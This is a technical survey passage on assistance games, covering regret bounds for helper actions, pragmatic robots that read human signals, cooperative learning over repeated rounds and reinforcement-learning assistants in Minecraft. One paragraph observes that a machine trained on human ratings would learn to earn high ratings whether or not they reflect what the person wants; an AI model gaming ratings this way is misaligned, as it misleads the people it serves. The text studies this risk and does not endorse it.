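The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the machine take turns setting variables in a formula to true or false, and the hidden goal is to make one clause of the formula true. The person flips a coin for each variable, so the machine learns nothing about which clause it is. The machine is guaranteed to succeed only if it has a good reply to every sequence of coin flips, and deciding whether such replies exist is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and Tadepalli call these cases "quite pathological",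 because people's actions usually reveal something about their goal before it is too late to help.

### When bad suggestions cost nothing

Suppose a person is walking through a building to one of eight rooms, and a program can open one door before each step. If it opens a door the person wants to use, it saves them some effort. If it opens the wrong door, the person opens the right one, as they would have done without the program.

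Fern and Tadepalli call this a *helper action* problem. The person must be competent without help, must accept any suggestion that is good for their goal, and must lose nothing when a suggestion is bad. The machine gets a reward of 1 for each suggestion the person accepts. A machine that knew the goal would never make a bad suggestion, so the regret relative to it is the number of suggestions the person rejects.

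Even with these restrictions, finding the best policy can be very hard:

| Problem | What the machine optimises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, predictable environment | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, random environment | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, predictable environment, up to k good actions for each goal in each state (k ≥ 2) | Largest possible number of rejections | NP-complete |
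| Helper actions, predictable environment, one good action for each goal in each state | Largest possible number of rejections | Polynomial time |

Getting close to the best policy is much easier. The machine keeps a list of the goals that are still possible. For each suggestion, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that suggestion would be good, then makes the suggestion with the highest total. This policy is short-sighted because it ignores what the machine might learn from the answer.

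If the person rejects the suggestion and does something else, the machine can remove every goal for which its suggestion was good or the person's action was bad. If the goals for which the suggestion was good had at least half of the remaining probability, this removes at least half of it. If they had less than half, so did the goals for which the person's action was good, because otherwise the machine would have suggested that action instead. The person's action was good for every goal that remains, so those goals have less than half of the earlier probability.

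So every rejection at least halves the total probability on the list. The true goal g always stays on the list, which means the total can't fall below its prior probability P(g). The number of rejections is therefore at most log₂(1/P(g)), and averaging this over the goals gives

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(g) × log₂(1/P(g)).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits. With eight equally likely rooms, each term is ⅛ × 3 and the entropy is 3 bits, so the person will never reject more than three suggestions, however many doors the walk goes through. With a million equally likely goals, the limit is 19. If one of the eight rooms has a probability of 90 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the bound on the average number of rejections drops to about 0.75.

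Fern and Tadepalli find the bound satisfying because the person would have to send the machine about this much information to communicate the goal efficiently. They also show that no policy can do much better in every case. Suppose the building has one entrance and the corridor forks three times on the way to the eight rooms. Any program will open the wrong door half the time at each fork, so it will average 1.5 rejections. This is half the upper bound. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe closing the gap as an open problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*.

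If there is only one good action for each goal in each state, the short-sighted policy is exactly optimal. The person then does the same thing whatever the machine suggests, so no suggestion is more informative than another. The proof weights the remaining goals by their prior probabilities alone, so it also requires that random changes in the environment carry no information about the goal, a condition missing from the theorem.

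If the machine uses a prior Q that differs from the true one, the number of rejections still has a limit unless Q gives the true goal a probability of zero. The bound becomes the average of log₂(1/Q(g)). If the program gives one room 90 per cent when all eight are equally likely, the bound rises from 3 to about 5.4. A program that treats all eight as equally likely keeps the limit of 3 rejections whatever the true probabilities are.

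The assumptions about the person are harder to satisfy. If the person takes a wrong turn by mistake or ignores a good suggestion out of habit, the program may permanently remove the true goal from its list, just as a single wrong answer ruins bisection with α = 1.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested a similar approach with 12 computer science graduate students. Their program used a more detailed model of the person, which started from the Boltzmann formula and adapted to each user. It also chose its actions by a different rule. After updating its belief b, it scored each action a in state s as

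Σ b(g) × Q_g(s, a), with the sum running over all goals g.

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking the action if the goal is g and the program has this information from then on. The rule is usually called *QMDP*. Fern and colleagues used approximate versions of it because they couldn't always calculate Q_g exactly.

In a game on a 7 × 7 grid, the students had to fetch an object and open a door at every step. Two versions of the program saved them 51 and 55 per cent of their actions, compared with the shortest route without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and a program given the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54 and 64 per cent. These figures probably understate the benefit a little, because real users without help wouldn't always take the shortest route.

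Another test simulated a user working through records of 810 real requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The program suggested three folders at a time and revised its suggestions as the user moved through the hierarchy. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an earlier program built for this task and 2.6 for the Windows default. The simulated user accepted every suggestion that shortened the route, but real users might not.

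The entropy bound doesn't explain these results, since it applies to a different rule. The cooking game isn't a helper action problem either, because the user can't ignore what the program does with the ingredients. Some students in the door game always took the same route whatever the program did, which breaks the assumption that people accept good suggestions. The program still saved about half of the actions when users took roundabout routes, so short-sighted help seems to work well even in cases where no one has proved that it must.

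In simulations of the door game, letting the program look three steps ahead raised the savings from 54 to 62 per cent, but it increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, looking ahead made no significant difference.

### Acting as if the uncertainty will soon be gone

The QMDP rule values each action as if the machine will know the goal by its next turn. It therefore assigns no value to the information an action might reveal, including the answer to a question. The rule can still choose useful actions while the goal is unclear, because an action that helps with several goals gets a high score. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses it for this reason in robots that a person partly controls. According to the paper, most earlier methods gave no help until they had predicted a single goal.

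How much a robot loses by acting on its best guess depends on whether the person's signals will eventually correct it. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study this for robots that receive noisy brain signals. At each step, their robot pursues whichever goal is most likely. If every pair of goals produces different patterns of signals, the expected number of steps it spends on a wrong goal is at most

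(K − 1) / (e^Γ − 1),

where K is the number of equally likely goals and Γ measures how different the signals are for the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. With eight goals and Γ = 0.1, the limit is about 67 steps, however long the task lasts. If two goals produce identical patterns, the expected number of wrong steps grows in proportion to the length of the task.

Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a signal is. Kim and colleagues compared two ways of decoding the same person's brain signals. Both identified the intended movement in 35.1 per cent of validation trials, but on new data one led to 9.6 times as much regret as the other, as their formula had predicted. However, the two methods also differed in accuracy on the new data (48.3 and 34.7 per cent), so the formula may not fully explain the difference in regret.

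These results require a new, independent signal at every step, and they don't allow the person to adapt their signals to the robot. In a short task, the person may get only one chance to signal before the robot has to act.

### A ceiling on what watching can reveal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which one chance isn't enough for a robot that uses ordinary IRL. A person and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. The person places the first block and the robot puts another on top of it. There are two possible goals. A tall L needs one more block on top and one at the side, while a wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, so these are the possible scores for the last two blocks:

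| Person's block, then robot's block | Person wants the L | Person wants the wide shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 0 | 2 |
| Side, top | 2 | 0 |
| Top, side | 2 | 0 |
| Top, top | 0 | −2 |

Someone working alone on the wide shape would put the next block at the side. Someone working alone on the L could do either, and the Boltzmann formula gives each option a probability of one half. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, then after a side placement Bayes' rule gives

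new b = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

With a prior of 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33, so the robot still gives the L twice the probability of the wide shape. Its expected score is 0.67 for placing the last block at the side and 1.33 for placing it on top, so it places it on top and completes the L. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and placed its own block at the side. That also completes the L, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it.

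The same thing happens for any prior b below one third. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the result for a perfectly rational one. With a smaller β, the robot would learn even less from the side placement.

More generally, suppose an action is among the k best actions for the true goal and among the m best for another goal. The robot's probability for the true goal can then rise no higher than

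m b / (m b + k b′),

where b and b′ are the prior probabilities of the true goal and the other one. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action. That is the case with the very first block, which everyone has to place whichever shape they want.

### From a solitary human to a pragmatic robot

The ceiling exists because the robot assumes the person is ignoring it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove that assumption in four steps, numbered 0 to 3. The figures below use a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape.

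1. *H0, the solitary human*, works as if the robot weren't there. For the wide shape, H0 chooses the side. For the L, H0 is indifferent.
2. *R1, the naive robot*, assumes that it is watching H0. It also makes errors according to the Boltzmann formula, with its own rationality constant, β_R. At β_R = 1, it follows a side placement with another side placement 34 per cent of the time and follows a top placement with another top placement 12 per cent of the time.
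3. *H2, the pedagogic human*, predicts how R1 will respond and chooses accordingly.
4. *R3, the pragmatic robot*, assumes that it is watching H2. This is the robot that actually works with the person. R1 exists only in its calculations.

H2's expected scores follow from R1's errors:

| H2's next block | H2 wants the L | H2 wants the wide shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Top | 1.76 | −0.24 |

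Both placements were equally good for the L when the person worked alone, but now the top is better, because a side placement leaves R1 less sure of the goal and more likely to spoil the L. A perfectly rational H2 therefore always chooses the top for the L and the side for the wide shape. When R3 sees a side placement, it can be certain that the person wants the wide shape, and it puts the last block at the side, even if its prior for the wide shape was only 1 per cent.

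### Why one round can be enough

The general pragmatic-pedagogic solution requires a search for a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other at every step of the game. In the block game, a single pass from H0 to R3 already gives an optimal pair. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this holds in every *action-separable* game, meaning a game that meets two conditions in the current state:

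- Every goal has its own signals. H2's best actions for one goal are never among H2's best actions for another.
- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the two players can still earn as much as they could have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

To prove this, suppose the person's goal is θ and they choose one of H2's best actions for it. By the first condition, a perfectly rational H2 would never choose this action for any other goal, so R3's belief in θ rises to 1. R3 then chooses the best reply for θ, and by the second condition the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair could. This is true for every θ, and no pair can do better than a fully informed one, so the joint policy is optimal. Since both players share one score, neither can gain by changing their policy alone.

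From then on, both players know the goal, and the rest of the game is ordinary planning. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after one step, which is correct in these games, though usually too optimistic.

The algorithm checks the two conditions and finds the signals at the same time:

1. For each human action, calculate R1's belief and the probabilities of its replies.
2. Use these to calculate the value of each action to H2 for each goal.
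3. List H2's best actions for each goal. If any action appears on two lists, stop, because the game isn't action-separable.
4. If any listed action prevents the players from earning the full-information maximum, stop for the same reason.
5. Otherwise, return the lists. The robot looks up the person's action, reads off the goal, and makes the best reply.

The running time is O(|Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|), so it grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. With ten of each, that is about 1,000 calculations. This excludes computing the full-information values, which requires solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal. That can be slow in a large environment, but it is far easier than planning over beliefs.

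### How much the theorem covers

Action-separable games are probably rare. Each goal needs its own signal, so there must be at least as many distinct human actions as goals, which rules out anything like the 10^400 goals in *AssistanceZero*. The paperclip game isn't action-separable either, since it has only three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and the person sometimes has to make a less valuable pair of items to signal. Even the block game is action-separable only after the first two blocks, because the person's first placement is the same for both goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one to future work.

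The theorem also requires a perfectly rational person. In the block game with a prior of 0.2 and β_R = 1, if the person's β is 5, a side placement raises the probability R3 assigns to the wide shape to 71 per cent, so the robot builds it. If the person's β is 1, the probability rises only to 31 per cent and the robot builds the L, as the naive robot would.

R3 relies on the errors of the imaginary robot R1, and this makes the signal fragile. If R1 never erred, it would complete the L after either placement. H2 would then have no reason to prefer one placement to the other, and the signal would disappear. For priors below one third, the difference between the two placements' values to H2 shrinks exponentially as β_R grows. These are the smallest values of the person's β for which R3 builds the wide shape when the prior is 0.2:

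| β_R of the imaginary robot | Person's β must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.7 |
| 10 | about 545 |
| 20 | about 430,000 |

A designer can avoid the largest numbers by setting β_R to 1, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do in most of their calculations. A very small β_R would also cause problems, because R1 would then reply almost at random whatever the person did. But a real person doesn't know which β_R the designer chose, so they have to find the signals some other way, perhaps by noticing that placing a block at the side is the obvious way to ask for the wide shape.

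If people don't signal at all, the pragmatic robot can do worse than the naive one. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, and those who want the L place their next block at random because they aren't thinking about the robot. The naive robot always builds the L, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot takes every side placement as a request for the wide shape, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that pairing a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't teach never does better than any other pairing of the two kinds of robot and person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least gives people more control over the result.

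Their evidence so far comes from calculations for the block game, which has two goals and two relevant actions. They haven't tested the robot with people.

They also describe the robot as *corrigible*, which usually means willing to accept correction. Here it means that for any goal the robot's prior doesn't rule out completely, the person has an action that will make the robot pursue it. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), the undergraduate thesis that presents the same approach, describes this as "responsive to correction". The naive robot fails this test whenever its prior for the wide shape is below one third, because no placement can change its guess in time. But the block game has no off switch and no way to take a block back, and the robot's list of goals always includes the one the person has in mind. The proof therefore covers correcting the robot's guess about which listed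 goal the person wants, but not stopping the robot or adding a goal that its designers left out.

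## Can a person and a machine learn to cooperate over repeated rounds?

A person and a machine that start without an agreed plan can learn one by playing the same game many times. Planning methods for sequential games need a prior that both players know, and even then the players may follow different conventions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume neither a shared prior nor shared conventions. They guarantee about 63 per cent of the best fixed joint policy's reward when the person uses one learning algorithm and the machine uses another.

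### The repeated game

Suppose a person comes into the kitchen every morning wanting tea, coffee or cocoa, and puts out either a cup or a mug. A machine sees the cup or mug but not what the person wants, and makes one of the three drinks. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. What the person wants can change from day to day, but not in response to what happened on earlier mornings.

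| | Does the person see it? | Does the machine see it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants today (θ) | Yes | No |
| Both players' actions | Yes | Yes |
| The reward they earned | Yes | Yes |
| What other actions would have earned | Yes | No |

The last row gives the person a big advantage. They know what they wanted, so they can work out afterwards what every other combination of vessel and drink would have been worth.

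*Assistance regret* measures how far the two players fall short together. Over T rounds, with θ_t as the preference in round t, it is

α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(π_H,t, π_A,t; θ_t).

The maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies, π_H for the person and π_A for the machine, while π_H,t and π_A,t are the policies the players used in round t. Setting α to 0.63 gives the 63 per cent benchmark, and 1 gives the full benchmark. The policies in the best fixed pair already match on what a cup means and what a mug means, so the regret includes whatever the players lose while they work out these meanings.

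### Shrinking the search

Even a modest game has a huge number of joint policies. If each player has five actions and the person has ten possible preferences, the person has 5^10 policies (an action for each preference) and the machine has 5^5 (a reply to each of the person's actions). Together they have 5^15 joint policies, or about 30 billion.

We can skip most pairs of policies. As in the modified Bellman update, we can find the person's best reply to each machine policy one preference at a time, so we only have to search the machine's 3,125 policies. This helps less in bigger games. If the person and the machine each have 20 actions, the machine alone has about 10^26 policies.

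Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat the machine's policy as a set of action pairs, such as "cup, tea" and "mug, cocoa", with one pair for each action of the person's. A person who knows this set will pick whichever pair is best for today's preference. The value of a set S for a preference θ is therefore the reward of its best pair:

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ), over the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S.

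These might be the rewards in the kitchen:

| Action pair | Person wants tea | Person wants coffee | Person wants cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, tea | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cup, coffee | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cup, cocoa | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mug, tea | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mug, coffee | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mug, cocoa | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the person wants each drink a third of the time, the pair "mug, coffee" is worth 0.53 on its own. If the set already contains "cup, tea", which is worth 0.47, adding "mug, coffee" raises the total only to 0.73, a gain of 0.27. The gain is smaller because "cup, tea" is already the better option on tea mornings and a tolerable one on coffee mornings.

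In every such game, adding a pair to a set never lowers the set's value, and it adds no more value to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Mathematicians call a function with these diminishing returns *submodular*, and they already have good approximate methods for maximising one.

Adding the best pair at each step doesn't always find the best set. In the kitchen example, this method would start with "mug, coffee" and earn 0.73. Making tea for a cup and cocoa for a mug is the best policy and earns 0.80, even though a person who wants coffee gets tea.

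### Where the 63 per cent comes from

The learning algorithm uses *fractional* plans, which may divide each reply among several drinks. For example, a plan might reply to a cup by making coffee half the time, and do the same for a mug. Fractional plans are much easier to optimise because the algorithm can improve them in small steps without getting stuck at a plan that is only locally best.

They are also too optimistic. Suppose a person who wants coffee gets 1 if it is available for either vessel and 0 otherwise. If each vessel is half assigned to coffee, the fractional calculation adds the two halves and counts coffee as always available. But to get a usable policy, the algorithm has to choose one drink for each vessel at random. It picks coffee for neither vessel a quarter of the time, so coffee is available only 75 per cent of the time.

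With five actions for the person and a weight of one fifth on the right reply to each, the real figure is 1 − (4/5)^5, or 67 per cent. As the number of actions grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. More generally, if the weights on good pairs add up to s, the chance that at least one good pair survives the random choice is at least 1 − e^(−s), while the plan's value in the fractional calculation is at most the smaller of s and 1. The ratio of the first bound to the second is lowest at s = 1. The same argument covers rewards between 0 and 1, because we can divide any reward into steps ("at least 0.2", "at least 0.4" and so on) and apply the argument to each step.

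The procedure printed in the paper's appendix can cause a problem if implemented as written, because it randomly picks a whole policy at a time. If half of the mixture is a policy that makes coffee for both vessels and the other half is one that makes it for neither, coffee is available only 50 per cent of the time. The published method that the proof relies on avoids this by randomly choosing one reply at a time.

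### Learning separately

So far, one planner chose both players' policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the person run this planner privately. Before each round, it picks a joint policy that would have done well for the preferences from earlier rounds, and the person carries out their half. The machine isn't given its half and has to discover it by trial and error.

This works only if the person's behaviour stays the same for long enough. If the person puts out a mug for cocoa on Monday and for tea on Tuesday, the machine has little chance of learning what a mug means. The planner therefore draws its fractional plan at random, with better odds for plans that would have earned more, and usually keeps the old plan when the odds have barely changed. It also makes the random choices that turn fractions into drinks once, at the start of the game, so an unchanged plan always gives the same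 policy. Over T rounds, the number of changes grows only about as fast as √T.

To adapt when the person's plan changes, the machine runs a separate learner for each of the person's actions, one for cups and one for mugs. Each learner keeps a weight for every drink and adjusts the weights only when the person takes that learner's action. A standard method called Fixed-Share also returns a little weight to every drink each time, so that a drink with a poor record can recover quickly after a change.

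The total regret is then at most

planner's regret + machine's tracking regret + δT.

The planner's regret is what the players would lose even if the machine followed the plan perfectly. The tracking regret is what the machine loses because it must relearn its half of the plan after every change. The last term covers the small probability δ that the planner changes the plan more often than expected, and setting δ to 1/T reduces this term to one unit of reward.

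### How many rounds it takes

The planner's regret grows as √T. The machine's tracking regret grows as √(T × the number of changes), which is about T^(3/4) because there are about √T changes. The first theorem therefore guarantees a total regret of order T^(3/4), leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Dividing by T gives an average regret per round of about 1/T^(1/4).

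The second theorem improves the total to order √T by letting the players agree on a code before the game. Whenever the planner switches plans, the person performs a secret sequence of actions that signals a new plan, then spells out the machine's new policy one reply at a time. If each player has five actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the secret sequence takes 12 rounds and the policy takes another five, so each change takes 17 rounds. The players choose the sequence at random, and the chance that it appears by accident during normal play is at most one in 10,000.

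No pair of algorithms can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the person has only one action, the machine needs that long to tell whether a preference occurs slightly more or slightly less than half the time. No one has yet shown whether the players can reach this rate without agreeing on a code.

If we ignore constants, the first theorem's bound on average regret falls to 0.01 after 100 million rounds, and the second's after 10,000. At one drink a day, that would take about 274,000 years and 27 years, respectively.

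The constants make this much worse. When each player has five actions, the full formulas for the two bounds, including their logarithms, give about 2 × 10^20 and 5 trillion rounds, even if we set the remaining unspecified constant to 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so the algorithms could well learn far faster. Their paper is entirely theoretical, so it has no experiments to show how much faster.

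### Why an efficient algorithm can't promise more

Suppose the person has k buttons that do nothing except send a signal. The machine has many possible replies, each of which satisfies only some preferences. Since it can attach only one reply to each button, finding the best joint policy means choosing the k replies that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, which also arises when a city chooses k sites for fire stations to reach the most houses.

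In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where k choices cover everything from instances where no k choices cover noticeably more than 63 per cent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a better learning algorithm could make this distinction. If an efficient pair of learners approached 70 per cent of the best possible reward, we could run them on randomly drawn preferences and check every joint policy they tried. We would have a reasonable chance of seeing a policy that satisfied close to 70 per cent of preferences if full coverage were possible, and no chance otherwise. This would be a fast randomised test for an NP-hard problem, so RP would equal NP.

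A single computer controlling both players would face the same limit, so the difficulty doesn't come from the players learning separately. The limit applies to large games. For the drinks machine, a planner can compare all nine policies, and for the five-action game it can easily compare all 3,125. The regret splits in the same way whatever planner the person uses, so in games of this size the players could approach 100 per cent of the benchmark, as long as the planner rarely switched policies.

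The theorem also still stands after OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. That conjecture, which had supported many other hardness results, was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes time 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also reports an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms are faster than the hypothesis allowed, but neither runs in polynomial time, so RP ≠ NP is as plausible as before. The refutation may make it easier to beat 63 per cent with an algorithm that takes more than polynomial time, which the theorem never ruled out.

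### When preferences react to the machine

The guarantee fails if the person's preferences can depend on earlier rounds. In a kitchen where only the right drink earns a reward of 1 and the vessel doesn't matter, the best fixed policy in hindsight uses the two vessels to signal the two drinks the person wanted most often. This policy succeeds at least two thirds of the time.

The learners can't match this if preferences change in the worst possible way. At any point in the game, at most one drink is more likely than not to follow a cup, and at most one is more likely than not to follow a mug. So there is at least one drink that the person has no better than an even chance of getting, whichever vessel they choose. If the person always wants such a drink, the players succeed at most half the time and lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. With ten drinks and nine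 vessels, they lose at least 0.4 per round.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this result for the full benchmark, but it also applies to the 63 per cent benchmark when there are enough preferences. With five drinks and four vessels, the best fixed policy succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. 63.2 per cent of that is 50.6 per cent, slightly more than the learners can guarantee.

The proof requires the two players to randomise independently, and people rarely change their preferences just to frustrate a machine. But milder cases seem quite ordinary. For example, someone might go off cocoa because the machine has learned to make it every morning. The theorems don't establish how well the algorithms would do in such a case.

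### What the guarantee asks of the person

The person's algorithm is far too complicated to carry out by hand. It samples from a probability distribution over fractional plans, each containing 25 numbers if both players have five actions. A person could use software for this, but they would have to enter their true preference after every round, as well as the reward for every combination of actions. Someone who could supply this information could also give it directly to the machine.

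The theorem also assumes that the person ignores how the machine behaves. The planner uses only the person's own past preferences, so even if the machine has been making tea for every mug, the person keeps putting out mugs for cocoa until the machine learns to make it. Real people would probably adapt, which might speed up the machine's learning or hinder it. The theorem doesn't cover either case.

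In the first theorem, the machine learns from the rewards, which are hidden from it in the original assistance game. It therefore doesn't need a belief about θ and only has to learn which reply to each action earns the most reward. In practice, the reward would probably have to be a rating from the person, and the machine would learn to get high ratings whether or not they reflect what the person wants.

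The second theorem avoids this problem because the machine in its proof follows the coded policy and doesn't use the rewards. But the machine then has nothing to infer, because the person works out what it should do and tells it in a code made of cups and mugs.

The guarantee can be weak because it is a percentage of the best possible reward. In the kitchen, that reward is 0.80, and 63.2 per cent of it is 0.51, less than the 0.53 a machine would earn by making coffee every morning. (The rounding argument raises the guarantee to 0.60 here, since there are only two vessels.) The percentage also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If we rescaled the rewards to run from 0.8 to 1, the worst possible behaviour would earn 0.8, and a guarantee of 63 per cent would be worthless. The guarantee is most informative when failures score close to zero and the best joint policy nearly always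 succeeds.

### When only the machine learns

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) requires much less of the person. In its model, the machine announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the person then does whatever is best for them given that policy. The person's reward function stays the same throughout, and the machine never sees rewards.

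The main example is a maze in which the machine controls the doors and the person moves through them. Announcing a policy amounts to choosing the maze's layout, so the machine can learn about the person's goal by changing the layout and watching where they go. The announcement also prevents the two from following conflicting conventions. Once the person has seen the machine's half of an optimal joint policy, their best response earns the full joint reward, even if other joint policies are also optimal.

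The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Announce a policy and observe how the person would act in every state.
2. Rule out every reward function under which that response wouldn't have been optimal.
3. Choose one of the remaining reward functions, using a random direction to decide which.
4. Calculate the best joint policy for that reward function and announce the machine's half of it next.

Step 2 gives a set of linear inequalities. In each state, the action the person chose must be worth at least as much as every alternative, and the value of an action is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states. A computer can therefore do step 3 with linear programming, a standard and efficient technique. The algorithm cannot determine the scale of the rewards or their zero point, but neither affects which policy is best.

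Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret goes to zero under three conditions. First, the person must always respond optimally. Second, the person must choose at random between equally good responses. Third, whenever the machine's guess about the reward leads to a joint policy that isn't optimal, the person must have some best response that would not be optimal if the guess were right.

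Learning to cooperate can fail in quite simple situations. Suppose there is a prize in each of two rooms, the one on the right is larger, and the machine can open only one door per episode. The person goes through whichever door is open, which doesn't show the machine which prize is larger, so it may keep opening the wrong door in some episodes forever. If it could open both doors at once, the person's choice would immediately show which prize is larger.

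The more control the machine has over the environment, the less likely this is. If it can create any environment, there is always one in which a single optimal response identifies the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. Designing that environment requires already knowing the reward function. But the machine can still check a guess by building the environment that would confirm it and seeing in one episode whether the person responds as expected.

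None of these results gives a rate, so we can't say how many episodes the machine needs.

Kleine Büning and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as Boltzmann-rational, with an unknown β. The machine estimates β and the reward function together by Bayesian inference, and it needs to observe only the path the person took, not their whole policy.

Choosing a policy to announce is then harder. As in the kitchen game with an error-prone cook, the machine can sometimes do better by making a poor option worse, so that the person picks it less often. But if the person ends up there anyway, the machine would do better to help. The best policy to announce therefore depends on the starting state, and there may be no single policy that is best from every state. Standard planning methods rely on such a policy existing. Kleine Büning and colleagues use an approximation that keeps two sets of values,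 one for what the person expects when planning and one for what will happen on average given the person's errors. In simulations, it did better than announcing the machine's half of the optimal joint policy. The advantage was largest with the most erratic partners and had almost disappeared at β = 20.

The experiments used a 7 × 7 maze with three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3, where the machine could unlock two doors at each step, and randomly generated environments with 200 states. They compared the interactive method with ordinary IRL, which was given only the partner's response to the machine's first policy. With an optimal partner, the interactive method had much lower regret after just a few episodes. With a partner at β = 10, ordinary IRL received a new path every episode, but always in the same environment. The extra paths helped, but paths through new environments helped considerably more.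 All the partners were simulated, and each result is an average over only five or ten runs.

### Many tasks for the same person

In the maze, the machine can change the environment but not the goal. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that faces a series of different tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward of its own, such as parking the car, and the person adds an unknown θ that is the same in every task, such as consideration for other drivers. If the machine can design the tasks, it can run a separate bisection for every state at the same time, and seven perfect demonstrations are enough to find each component of θ to within 0.01. If it has no say in the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates the right policy whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid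 of possible values of θ and acts as if the centre were correct, so every mistake lets it discard about half of the ellipsoid. The number of mistakes, over any number of tasks in any order, is at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of components of θ. For ten components and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,570. In the worst case any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as d × log(1/ε). This is a stronger kind of guarantee than a vanishing average, because the mistakes eventually stop. However, the machine may never learn θ itself if the tasks don't reveal it. The bound also depends on the person demonstrating a complete optimal policy each time. If they show only a single path, Amin and colleagues have to collect a batch of mistakes before each update, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε². A wrong demonstration is worse, since it can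 remove the true θ from the ellipsoid, and the algorithm has no way to put it back.

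## Can reinforcement learning handle problems too large for exact methods?

A neural network trained by trial and error can help people in games far too large to solve exactly. In a Minecraft game with more than 10^400 possible goals, such a network built about a quarter of the average house for a simulated partner without seeing the plans, and real players found it fairly helpful. Similar training has taught language models to ask more useful questions. But there is no proven limit on how far these assistants fall short of the best policy, and they all learn from a simulated person who may not behave like a real one.

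### Turning the game into a training loop

*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trying actions and making the ones that lead to more reward more likely. For an assistance game, researchers usually fix the human's policy first, so only the machine learns. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal θ from a large collection.
2. Give θ to a simulated human, who starts working towards it.
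3. Let the assistant act in the same environment. It sees the states and the human's actions, but not θ.
4. Score the two players together, using the reward for θ.
5. Adjust the assistant's network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The training program uses θ to calculate the reward. The assistant's policy is never given θ, so the assistant can only score well by working out the goal from what the human does. After training, it needs no reward and adapts to each new person within a single game.

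The exact planners keep a probability for every possible goal, which is impossible with 10^400 goals. A network needs a substitute for these probabilities, usually a *recurrent* layer, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Without some memory, the assistant could not use what earlier actions revealed about the goal.

Fixing the simulated human's behavior also means that even perfect training would find only the best response to that behavior. If the simulated human never teaches, for example, the assistant has no reason to learn how to interpret teaching.

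In an early attempt, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained both players together on a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of object. Only the stand-in for the human knew which kind to collect. The pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the stand-in alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the goal. An assistant without memory never collected anything. In another version, the assistant learned to ask about an object by stepping into its partner's view. Ten people who played an image-based version scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, but the assistant went after the wrong kind of object in 12 per cent of games. The researchers attribute these errors to habits the two networks had developed together, which is another case of mismatched conventions.

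### A house that only one player can see

*AssistanceZero* moves to a much bigger game, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft and the assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and block type, there are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. A placement or removal that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns 1, and one that takes it further away loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.)

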